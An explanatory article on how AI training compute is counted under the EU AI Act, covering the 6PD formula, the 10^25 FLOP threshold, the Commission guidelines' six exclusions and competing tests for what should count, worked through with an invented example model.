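# What Is Left Out When an AI Model's Training Compute Is Counted

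## How training compute is counted and which list of exclusions applies

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model is. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a company that spends more than 10^25 arithmetic operations on training a general-purpose model takes on extra duties of risk assessment, security and reporting. (A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of different tasks competently, as the large language models behind chatbots can.)

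The main training run is only part of the computing that goes into such a model. Developers also test it, run unsuccessful experiments, have other models write training text, and train helper models that grade the main model's answers. Only some of this work shapes the finished model, so the total depends on what a developer may leave out. In the EU, an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists six kinds of compute that developers need not count. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office.

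### FLOP, passes and the formula 6PD

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Both lawyers and engineers confuse this quantity with FLOPS, or FLOP per second, which is a speed.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It processes text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. In a forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the layers to predict what comes next. For each token, it multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token.

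Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works back from the error in the prediction to find how each parameter should change. Here every parameter costs two multiply-and-add steps. One works out how the error depends on the parameter itself. The other works out how the error depends on the number that came into the layer, because the layer below needs that figure for its own calculation. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together cost 6. (Changing the parameters afterwards costs something too, but it happens once for a large batch of tokens, so it hardly registers.)

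Multiply by the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D, and the total training compute C is

C ≈ 6PD

The European Commission gives this formula in the annex, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. D counts every token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained for 164 passes over a set of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion and C is about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. Numerical precision doesn't affect the count, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it uses far fewer resources.

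The formula 6PD suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate training compute, often several times over.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the same text, which grows with the text's length. According to a footnote in the annex, this omission is negligible when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any large model meets that condition at any realistic length, and the footnote appears to be a mistake. A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, has about 12Ld² parameters if it has L layers of width d, so a forward pass takes about 24Ld² FLOP per token. Comparing tokens across a context of n tokens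 adds about 2Lnd FLOP, or n/12d times as much. The omission is therefore negligible only when the width d, typically some thousands, is well above n/12. With a width of 8,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens, the omission is about 8%. With texts of 100,000 tokens, it is slightly larger than everything the formula counts.

For the arithmetic on exclusions it helps to have one fixed example. Model M is an invented dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, mostly in texts short enough for the formula to hold. Its pre-training, the long first run on a broad mass of text, comes to

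6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

of which the forward passes make up 2.1×10^24 and the backward passes 4.2×10^24. A single Nvidia H100 chip, running without pause at the peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second that the Commission uses in its examples, would need about 200 years for it.

Model M is at 63% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its developer could reach the threshold by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It could also reach it with the same pre-training run if 3.7×10^24 FLOP of other work were counted. The exclusions therefore matter for a model of this size, but they matter very little for one whose pre-training alone took 10^26 FLOP.

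### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51(2) of the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A model above it is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly one whose reach or failures could do serious harm across the EU market, or to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

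The company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name (the Act's word is "provider") must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of the total passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Since developers allocate their computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method used.

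Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion. If the model is open-source, its provider also loses the usual exemptions from documentation duties. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

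A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It can support them with evidence such as benchmark results, and it bears the burden of proof. The duties apply while the Commission considers the matter. Safety measures don't help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to reduce.

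The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act (a different annex from the one with the exclusions). In its online Q&A about the Act, the Commission mentions a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can decide such a case. It does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model.

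So pre-training alone does not give the provider of Model M extra duties. The provider acquires them if the rest of the countable compute reaches 3.7×10^24 FLOP, or if the European Commission designates the model. The Commission can also change the threshold without going through the full legislative procedure, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Two meanings of "training compute"

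Paragraphs 118 to 122 of the guidelines' annex deal with what belongs in the total. (The body of the guidelines refers readers to paragraphs 115 and 116 for the definitions. The numbering seems to have shifted, since the definitions are in 118 and 119.)

In paragraph 118, the European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters (its weights). For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model, which is a wider measure. The wider meaning also applies to anyone still assessing whether a model has systemic risk. Model M's provider therefore can't end its assessment just because the narrow figure is below 10^25.

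The narrow meaning is used to test whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Model M's training compute is 63 times that threshold. The narrow meaning is also used in the rule for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Model M would be 2.1×10^24 FLOP on the pre-training figure.

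The European Commission's staff don't always distinguish between the two. The Commission's online answers use "cumulative compute" for both the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds. The annex is worded more carefully, and the difference is unlikely to change the result for most models near the lower threshold.

### What the cumulative total includes

The wider meaning is based on recital 111 of the Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not themselves create duties. Under recital 111, the cumulative amount includes computing used before deployment for any work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, usually much shorter than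 pre-training.

In paragraph 119, the European Commission does not give a complete list of what to count, because the methods are too varied and change too fast. Instead, it sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

The recital and the Commission's general rule don't quite match, because the recital depends on what the developer intended and the rule depends on what the compute contributed. Suppose Model M's developer generates a large batch of synthetic data to improve the model's results in mathematics, then discards it because it proves useless. The recital's wording covers the compute used, since the purpose was to enhance capabilities. Under the general rule, that compute is much easier to leave out, and the Commission does exclude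 failed experiments of this kind.

The period over which compute is counted is also loosely defined. The recital covers only compute used before deployment, but the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life, and asks providers to monitor their compute throughout. Its online answers add that a release under a new name is still the same model if it descends from the same pre-training run by the same provider. If Model M's developer published three improved versions over two years, each with heavy additional training, the safe reading is that all the training compute goes into one running total.

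Paragraph 120 also explicitly covers synthetic data. If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data it discarded. The Commission's example is a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. All 100 count because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. Generation needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If Model M generated 1 trillion tokens and its developer kept a tenth, the developer would add 1.4×10^23 FLOP to the count, rather than the 1.4×10^22 FLOP for the kept tokens alone.

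Under paragraph 121, if a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the total. If Model M's developer had started from the weights of an older model that took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be 1.03×10^25 FLOP, and Model M would be above the threshold.

### The six exclusions

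Paragraph 122 contains the list of compute that "need not be included" in the cumulative total:

- Compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from anything else on the internet.
- Purely diagnostic compute, which tells the developer what a model does without improving it, as in evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).
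- Compute that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique, or failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards.
- The training of parent models in distillation, a method in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the parent).
- The training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score the main model's outputs, and value functions, which predict the reward still to come.
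- The recomputation of activations, where the computer calculates intermediate results a second time because storing them would take too much memory.

"Need not" makes the exclusions optional, so a provider whose records don't separate evaluation runs from training runs may count both. Two providers with identical models can therefore report different totals while both follow the guidelines, which makes the figures harder to compare. A provider close to the threshold also has a reason to use every exclusion, while one far above it has little reason to do so.

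The European Commission describes the six exclusions as examples and warns that the list may change as technology evolves. A provider could therefore argue that another kind of compute is similar enough to be excluded, although the general rule favours counting it. The Commission may also remove items that are now on the list.

As worded, the list of exclusions applies to the cumulative total. Paragraph 118 has no such list for the narrow meaning, the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This probably makes no difference for five of the items, since testing a model or training a separate reward model doesn't directly update the main model's weights. It is less clear whether recomputed activations count under the narrow meaning, because the recomputation happens during the backward pass that produces the updates.

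### Legal force and current version

The guidelines do not bind providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and assess each model case by case. A provider that leaves out one of the six items therefore has good protection, because it is following the stated view of the only body that can fine it for the omission. The protection is not complete, because a court could disagree with the Commission. For example, Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation without distinguishing between public and private data, so a court could conclude that the first exclusion is narrower than the Commission thinks or has no basis.

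The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered two areas: safety and security, and copyright and summaries of training data. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

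Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, raises doubt about whether the list has changed since 2025, because it dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The first date, a Saturday, is very likely a slip for 18 July 2025, when the Commission published the guidelines. The second may only be the date of an update to the European Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, since the passage under that date closely follows the page's wording. The contents that Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 criterion, are those of the 2025 text. The firm also goes through the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, and reports no change to the 10^25 threshold.

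Other records also suggest that the guidelines have not been amended. In May 2026, the European Commission's publication page for them still carried the date 18 July 2025 and offered only one version, in the 24 official languages. As of June 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* began with a consultation in April and May 2025 and ended with publication that July. These records don't rule out an amendment in the second half of 2026, but no report of one has surfaced, so the July 2025 list of exclusions is the one to use. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when practice or technology requires it, and that it may amend or withdraw them.

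On 18 July 2025 the Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes formal adoption as a step that would follow translation. The translations now exist, but it is uncertain whether formal adoption followed. This matters little because the guidelines were never going to be binding. The overview's summary of the annex's list leaves out the parent models in distillation, which is a reason to check the annex itself before relying on an exclusion.

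## Four tests for deciding whether compute counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list six exclusions but give no principle for deciding what else to exclude. Training methods change faster than guidelines do, so developers will eventually use compute in ways nobody has listed, and someone will have to decide whether it counts. They could apply any of four tests: what the developer intended the compute for, what it contributed, whether it changed the model's weights or made something only this model could use, or simply whether the developer used it. The main training run counts under all four tests, but they give quite different results for the six exclusions.

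### Intent

The intent test follows recital 111 and counts work meant to enhance the model's capabilities. It assumes that a regulator can find out an activity's purpose and that this purpose is a fair guide to what the model ends up able to do.

The purpose of compute is easy to identify for pre-training and harder to identify for mixed work. Suppose a team runs a mathematics benchmark on Model M every night to track its progress, then uses the scores to choose the next batch of training data. The same compute both measures the model and helps improve it.

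Purpose can also be a poor guide to capability. Suppose a developer trains a large model to sell, and a year later uses it as the parent in distillation. The intent test leaves out the parent's training because nobody had the student in mind at the time. If the developer had trained the same parent only to teach the student, the test would count that training, even though the student would be identical.

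The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) proposed a narrower reading of the recital, in which only activities that form part of training, or feed directly into it, would count. It excluded everything before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototypes, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings). It also excluded scaffolding, the software around a finished model that helps it use tools or work in steps. This is hardly a test of intent any more, since developers tune hyperparameters to get a better model, and the draft excluded that work because it came too early and contributed too indirectly.

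The draft had no exclusion for distillation parents or auxiliary models. The Commission added both between April and July, and didn't explain why.

### Contribution

The final guidelines drop the timing cut-off. Their general rule is instead to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This test has a clear advantage over one based on intent, because a developer can't change the result by describing the work differently. Training meant only to make a model safer counts if it also makes the model more capable.

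This test assumes that someone can trace cause and effect through a development process, and that there is a sensible place to stop. Deciding where to stop is harder than tracing. An AI coding assistant that helped write Model M's training software contributed to Model M. So did earlier models whose failures taught the engineers what to avoid and, less directly, whatever those models learned from.

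Even activation recomputation is hard to classify. The finished model would be just as capable if the computer had stored the intermediate results, so recomputing them seems to add nothing. But the developer's machines may have been unable to store them, in which case there might have been no model of that size without recomputation. "Contributed" therefore needs a narrower meaning than "the model would have been worse without it", and the European Commission indicates one only through its examples.

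### Parameter updates and reuse

The most detailed test comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, start from a rule that all compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the final, deployed model counts. For doubtful cases they propose two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
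- Does it create training inputs that are specific to this model, because they depend on the state the model is in at that moment?

If the answer to either question is yes, the compute counts. The second question separates compute used for one model from compute used to make a resource that other models can share. A set of synthetic textbook exercises is useful to anyone who trains a language model, so Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate it, as they would for any other dataset. Rewards for a model's own latest answers are of little use for training a different model, so the compute that produced them counts.

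They call this approach inclusion by default, which is slightly misleading because the default applies only to compute that affects the weights fairly directly. Two "no" answers exclude a computation from the total, however much it improved the model.

Suppose the 1 trillion tokens that Model M generated in the earlier example were exercises of this kind. Generating them took 1.4×10^23 FLOP, and training on the tenth that the developer kept took another 4.2×10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues count only the training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.8×10^23 FLOP, unless the exercises are publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach conflicts with the law here, since recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

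Two further rules deal with measurement. One would require developers to estimate their compute both from the hardware (number of chips, running time, peak speed and utilisation) and from the formula 6PD, then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware figure for Model M were 1.4 times the formula figure, or 8.8×10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean would be about 7.5×10^24. (The study's annex says harmonic mean instead, which makes a difference of about 1% in this case.)

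Hardware records usually include everything that ran on the machines, whether or not it belongs in the total. Unless the developer removes the excluded work from the hardware figure before averaging, the average will include part of that work.

The remaining rule lets developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, although the regulator can still ask for them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the measurement error that remains after averaging. They also argue that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so an error this small seldom matters. That is true for most models, but not for one whose tracked compute is between 8×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because the untracked work could put it over the EU threshold. Model M is safely below that range. Its untracked work could add at most about 1.6×10^24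 FLOP, for a total of 7.9×10^24.

The study has no official standing. The JRC published it on 10 October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), almost three months after the guidelines, and an editors' note describes the contents as the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position. However, the study came from a pool of 15 outside experts whose input the European Commission says it took into account. It is a good guide to the advice available to the Commission, but much less reliable on what the Commission meant.

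### AlphaGo Zero

Erben and colleagues illustrate their test with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any earlier Go program. The way it used compute makes it a useful example, although the AI Act's threshold would not apply to it because it isn't a general-purpose model.

AlphaGo Zero had a neural network that suggested moves for a given board position. Before each move in a practice game, a search procedure called Monte Carlo Tree Search used the network to explore many possible continuations and produced a better suggestion than the network's own. The network then trained on the improved suggestion, which made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

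According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move, about 540 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. A count limited to the forward and backward passes of training would leave out 99.8% of the compute.

The search passes the intent test because its purpose in those games was to produce something to learn from. It also passes the contribution test, because the network learned from nothing else. Under the JRC study's rules, the search didn't change any weights itself, so it counts only if it created inputs specific to this model. Erben and colleagues say that it did. The positions came from the network's own play at a given stage, and they argue that the positions would be much less valuable for training a different network. They count both the search and the training.

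The result is surely right, but the argument about reuse is weaker than it sounds. Earlier Go programs learned from the games of human experts, which were not specific to the program's current state. Games by a superhuman player would probably be good training material too. Reusability is a matter of degree, and a developer that used a lot of compute on search would have good reason to argue that its games were a dataset.

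Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If Model M writes many attempts at each problem and learns from a few, most of the compute goes into writing them. Under the JRC study's rules, that compute counts because the attempts come from the current model and training on them responds to its current strengths and weaknesses. But a developer that saved the same attempts and published them as worked solutions could describe them as reusable.

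### Everything upstream

The broadest test avoids these distinctions by counting all the compute a developer uses in developing a model. Its more workable form exempts resources that are open to everyone and work that only reduces risk. The first exemption means that a developer needn't account for compute that went into public datasets and models. The second exists because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to do less safety testing.

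The main argument for this test is that it limits loopholes. Any exclusion gives developers a reason to move work into the excluded category, and a rule with few exclusions leaves little room for that. The test also assumes that the total compute a developer uses is a reasonable guide to capability. This is plausible, since companies don't run expensive experiments for no reason, but an inefficient developer would report a higher total than an efficient one for the same model.

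Counting research compute would raise the total substantially. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three. If the same were true of Model M, its 6.3×10^24 FLOP would be less than half of the compute its developer used for it, so the total would be above 1.26×10^25 FLOP and the model would be over the threshold. However, the comparison includes only three companies and covers each company's research as a whole. The main difficulty with this test is that research usually serves several models, some of which don't exist yet, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

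The exemption for risk reduction is also hard to apply. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from capability training and can itself make a model more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably is one example. The exemption works better for testing, which doesn't change the model, than for any kind of training.

### The industry position

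The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that major AI developers set up to work on safety standards, published its own principles in 2024. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out two things that later appeared in some form in the Commission's list.

Two kinds of compute are excluded. Activation recomputation is excluded because it only saves memory and doesn't make the resulting model more capable. Discarded versions or branches of a model are excluded because information from them is not "explicitly included" in the final model. However, a developer that tries ten training recipes and keeps the best has used the results of all ten to choose the final model. The second exclusion therefore depends on treating that choice as different in kind from data or weights.

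The Forum also says that models count as one only if the developer trained them at least partly together, so a chat model and a separate safety filter would each have their own total. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which is about 3.2×10^23 FLOP for Model M. The AI Office's April draft used the same 5% figure, but the Commission's final text allows a 30% error margin in the overall estimate. That margin is for measurement uncertainty and doesn't allow a provider to knowingly leave out 30% of the compute.

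One of the Forum's principles concerns reporting rather than counting. If several variants of the same base model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as every six months. Some of the companies behind these principles would have to comply with compute thresholds, and the principles generally keep compute totals and paperwork down, so the arguments for them need careful scrutiny. The argument about recomputation is still a good one.

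Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, endorsed the Forum's guidance on measurement but recommended counting even less, only pre-training. They argued that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning typically adds only about 1% more compute. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would mean measuring the model's compute repeatedly.

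The figures have since changed. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training, the stage after pre-training. At that share, Model M would need about 1.6×10^24 FLOP of post-training, still well short of the 3.7×10^24 that separates it from the threshold. The JRC study includes post-training in the total and says that its authors would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

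### How the tests judge the six exclusions

In the table below, "in" means the compute counts and "out" means it doesn't. The column on updates and reuse applies the rules of Erben and colleagues, and the last column applies the Frontier Model Forum's brief. In those two columns, "stated" marks a verdict the source gives directly. The other verdicts are inferences from the tests. The Commission's verdict is "out" in every row.

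| Kind of compute | Intent | Contribution | Updates and reuse | Everything upstream | Industry position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating public synthetic data | In if the purpose was to train this model | In | Out (stated) | Out, as an open resource | Not covered |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Out | Out | Out | Out if only for safety, otherwise in | Not covered |
| Experiments that only teach the developers | In if aimed at this model | In | Out (stated for failed and discarded work) | In | Out (stated for discarded branches) |
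| Training distillation parents | In if the developer trained the parent for this purpose | In | Out if the parent is frozen (stated) | In, unless the parent is open | Not covered |
| Training reward models and value functions | In | In | Out if frozen, in if the models depend on each other during training (stated as a general rule) | In, unless only for safety | Not covered |
| Recomputing activations | Out | Probably out | Unclear | In | Out (stated) |

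None of the columns matches the Commission's list. The test based on updates and reuse comes closest, but it differs in two ways. When a frozen model, meaning one that no longer changes, helps to train another, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run it. They count the training of both models if the two train together and depend on each other. Their reasoning therefore seems to include a value function, which usually learns alongside the main model, but the Commission excludes it by name.

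The other difference is recomputation, which Erben and colleagues don't discuss. Read literally, the question about parameter updates seems to include it, because the recomputed values are used directly to calculate the update. But Erben and colleagues say their analysis agrees with many of the Forum's practices, and they would probably not want a developer's total to depend on how much memory its chips had.

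### Why contribution alone cannot produce the list

The European Commission contrasts its exclusions with the general rule on contribution, which suggests that the excluded compute doesn't contribute. The Commission says this about evaluations. But the compute used to train a distillation parent does contribute, because the student is trained to imitate the parent. A reward model also contributes, because its scores determine what the main model learns. The Commission itself says that compute for exploratory research contributes to capabilities, though "only through lessons learnt by humans".

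The example of Model M shows that whether compute counts depends little on how much it contributes to a model. If Model M started from the weights of an older model that took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, that compute would count and put Model M over the threshold. If its developer instead used the older model as a parent in distillation, the 4×10^24 FLOP would not count. The older model contributes in both cases, and it is far from obvious that it contributes less as a parent. The Commission must have other reasons for its list, but it states very few of them.

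Traceability is the only practical reason given for excluding an item. It applies to publicly accessible synthetic data, which a developer may be unable to tell from other public data. That reason is sound for data that other people made, but not for a developer's own data, which the developer can identify. If a developer published all the games that a program played against itself, the wording of the exclusion would seem to cover the search compute that produced them. If the proportions matched AlphaGo Zero's, 99.8% of the compute would go uncounted. A provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, since the reason for the exclusion doesn't support it.

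Traceability also seems to explain part of the exclusion for parents. A developer that pays to use another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues argue that when one model helps to train another, nobody could tell, even with full disclosure, how much of the helper's training compute had turned into improvements in the main model. But the Commission also excludes a parent that the developer trained itself, even though the developer knows how much compute that took.

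Comparability may fill this gap. If a developer had to count its own parents but not rented ones, two identical students could have very different totals, and a company could lower its total by buying outputs instead of producing them. Erben and colleagues say they want figures to be comparable between companies, and they object to treating in-house synthetic data differently from purchased data. The Commission gives no such reason for its list. Figures would also be comparable if every developer counted both kinds of parent and estimated the compute where necessary. In its April draft, the AI Office allowed reasonable estimates for synthetic data from other companies' models.

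The wording on parent and auxiliary models may reflect a concern about double counting. Both exclusions apply "whether or not" the parent or auxiliary model is the same as the model whose compute the provider is adding up. Taken literally, this would let a provider exclude all of a model's training compute if the model had served as its own parent, which can't be the intention. It makes more sense as a rule against counting the same training run twice, once as the model's own and once as its parent's.

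Double counting is a weaker reason to exclude compute when the parent is a separate model. Nobody adds up the totals of different models, so one training run can appear in several of them without harm. The Commission accepts this for inherited weights. If a developer builds five models from the same starting weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward all five.

In the guidelines, the European Commission mentions the burden on companies when it explains why it uses training compute to identify general-purpose models. It says the conditions should be simple to check and that compute is reasonably straightforward to estimate. The same concern plausibly also shaped the list of exclusions. It is a good reason to exclude small helper models that a developer trains and throws away, but a poor reason to exclude a large parent model that the developer has already placed on the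 EU market, because the AI Act requires technical documentation for such a model, including the compute used to train it.

Traceability and comparability together best explain why parent models are on the list, though even for items where one of these reasons is explicit, the other is an inference. A provider seeking an exclusion that the Commission hasn't listed would therefore have a stronger argument if it could show that different companies could not measure the compute consistently, even if they all tried to. Showing that the compute reached the model indirectly would not be enough, since the compute used to generate private synthetic data also does that and still counts.

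## Evaluations, red-teaming and experiments that only inform the developers

Testing a model, or trying out a training method on a small scale, doesn't change the model itself, though developers may train it differently after seeing the results. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used for both kinds of work, because it affects the model only through people's decisions.

The exclusion for testing covers "purely diagnostic processes" such as red-teaming and evaluations, in which the developer gives the model tasks and scores its answers. The exclusion for experiments covers compute that enhances capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research and failed attempts to generate synthetic data.

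This exclusion covers tests that are purely diagnostic and experiments that only inform the developers. It doesn't apply when a test's output becomes training data or when the developer keeps the weights or data an experiment produced.

The exclusions overlap, which helps providers leave evaluation compute out of the count. Nearly every serious evaluation affects what engineers do next, so a strict reader could argue that it isn't purely diagnostic. The exclusion for human lessons would still cover the compute, because engineers have to learn something from the scores before they can act on them.

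### When a test stops being only a test

The easy case is a benchmark that the developer runs after training. Model M answers a fixed set of questions, a program marks the answers, and the developer publishes the score. None of this changes the weights, so the compute is not counted in the total.

Tests during training are harder to classify. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Suppose Model M's developer evaluates the last twenty checkpoints and releases the best one. The evaluations make the released model slightly better, since a checkpoint picked at random would probably have scored lower. Their compute still doesn't count, because a person read the scores and chose the checkpoint. Erben and colleagues would also exclude it, but because choosing among finished weights contributes nothing to a weight update.

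If the best checkpoint isn't the last one, some of the training run itself might be left out of the count. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens but releases the weights from after 14 trillion. Training on the final trillion took 4.2×10^23 FLOP, and none of those updates are in the released model. The developer could argue that this last stretch only showed it where to stop. That argument fits the wording of the exclusion, but it is of little use because the provider has to estimate the total before the run begins, when nobody knows which checkpoint will be best.

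Many training programs measure the model's error on a reserved set of text and automatically stop the run when the error stops falling. Read literally, neither exclusion covers those measurements, because they improve the model without anyone first learning from them. The compute is negligible, so regulators are unlikely to care. The problem is more awkward when test scores determine the training data. If a researcher sees weak geometry scores and orders more geometry problems, the model improves through something a person learned. A script could order the same problems from the same scores without anyone learning anything, and the compute and the resulting model would be identical.

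Erben and colleagues would count the script's version. They list active learning, in which the choice of data depends on the model's current performance, among the processes that belong in the total. Their criteria include nothing about who makes the choice, so the researcher's version arguably belongs there too. Counting both is more consistent than the Commission's wording, but it would also count a good deal of ordinary evaluation.

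Red-teaming compute that was first excluded can count later if the developer trains on the results. Suppose an attacking model of the same size as Model M holds a million conversations with it, each 10,000 tokens long, to find prompts that make it misbehave. Both models process every conversation, so the exercise takes 2.8×10^21 FLOP, which isn't counted because the exercise is a test. A month later, the safety team takes the 20,000 conversations in which the attack worked, writes better replies and fine-tunes Model M on them. The conversations are now private synthetic data, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, including samples that were discarded. Read literally, that rule covers all million conversations, because the developer needed them to find the 20,000.

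The general rule depends on what compute contributed, whatever its original purpose. The developer could object, with some justification, that it would have run the tests anyway and that the training data were a by-product, but the compute would still count. The rule also covers compute that "will contribute", so a developer that already plans to reuse its transcripts can't treat the exercise as a pure test. In this example the compute is only 0.04% of pre-training, so counting it makes little difference.

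An evaluation suite can double as a reinforcement learning environment, since both consist of tasks, a place for the model to work on them and a program that scores the result. A run is diagnostic if the developer only reports the scores, and training if the developer uses them to update the model's weights. In a training run, the compute used to generate the model's attempts counts because the model learns from them. Earlier test runs on the same tasks remain diagnostic, provided the developer never trained on those attempts.

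Before reinforcement learning starts, a developer may run the model on every task and drop those it always solves or never solves, since it would learn little from them. This looks like evaluation but probably isn't. With 100,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would take Model M about 2.2×10^21 FLOP. If software drops the tasks automatically, the results shape the training set without a person having to learn anything from them, so it is safer to count this compute.

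### How much compute testing takes

Testing takes less compute per token than training because it needs only forward passes. Model M uses 1.4×10^11 FLOP to process a token in a test and three times as much to train on one.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes one of the larger public evaluations of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Nine models made 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The evaluation cost about $40,000, and its logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. Processing that many tokens with Model M would take 3.5×10^20 FLOP, or 1/18,000 of its pre-training compute. Testing a single agent costs far less, with a median of roughly $800 for eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*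 (2026).

A developer would test its own model more thoroughly than a public leaderboard can. If Model M processed 10^11 tokens in evaluations, 40 times the number in the leaderboard's logs, the compute would be

2 × (70×10^9) × 10^11 = 1.4×10^22 FLOP

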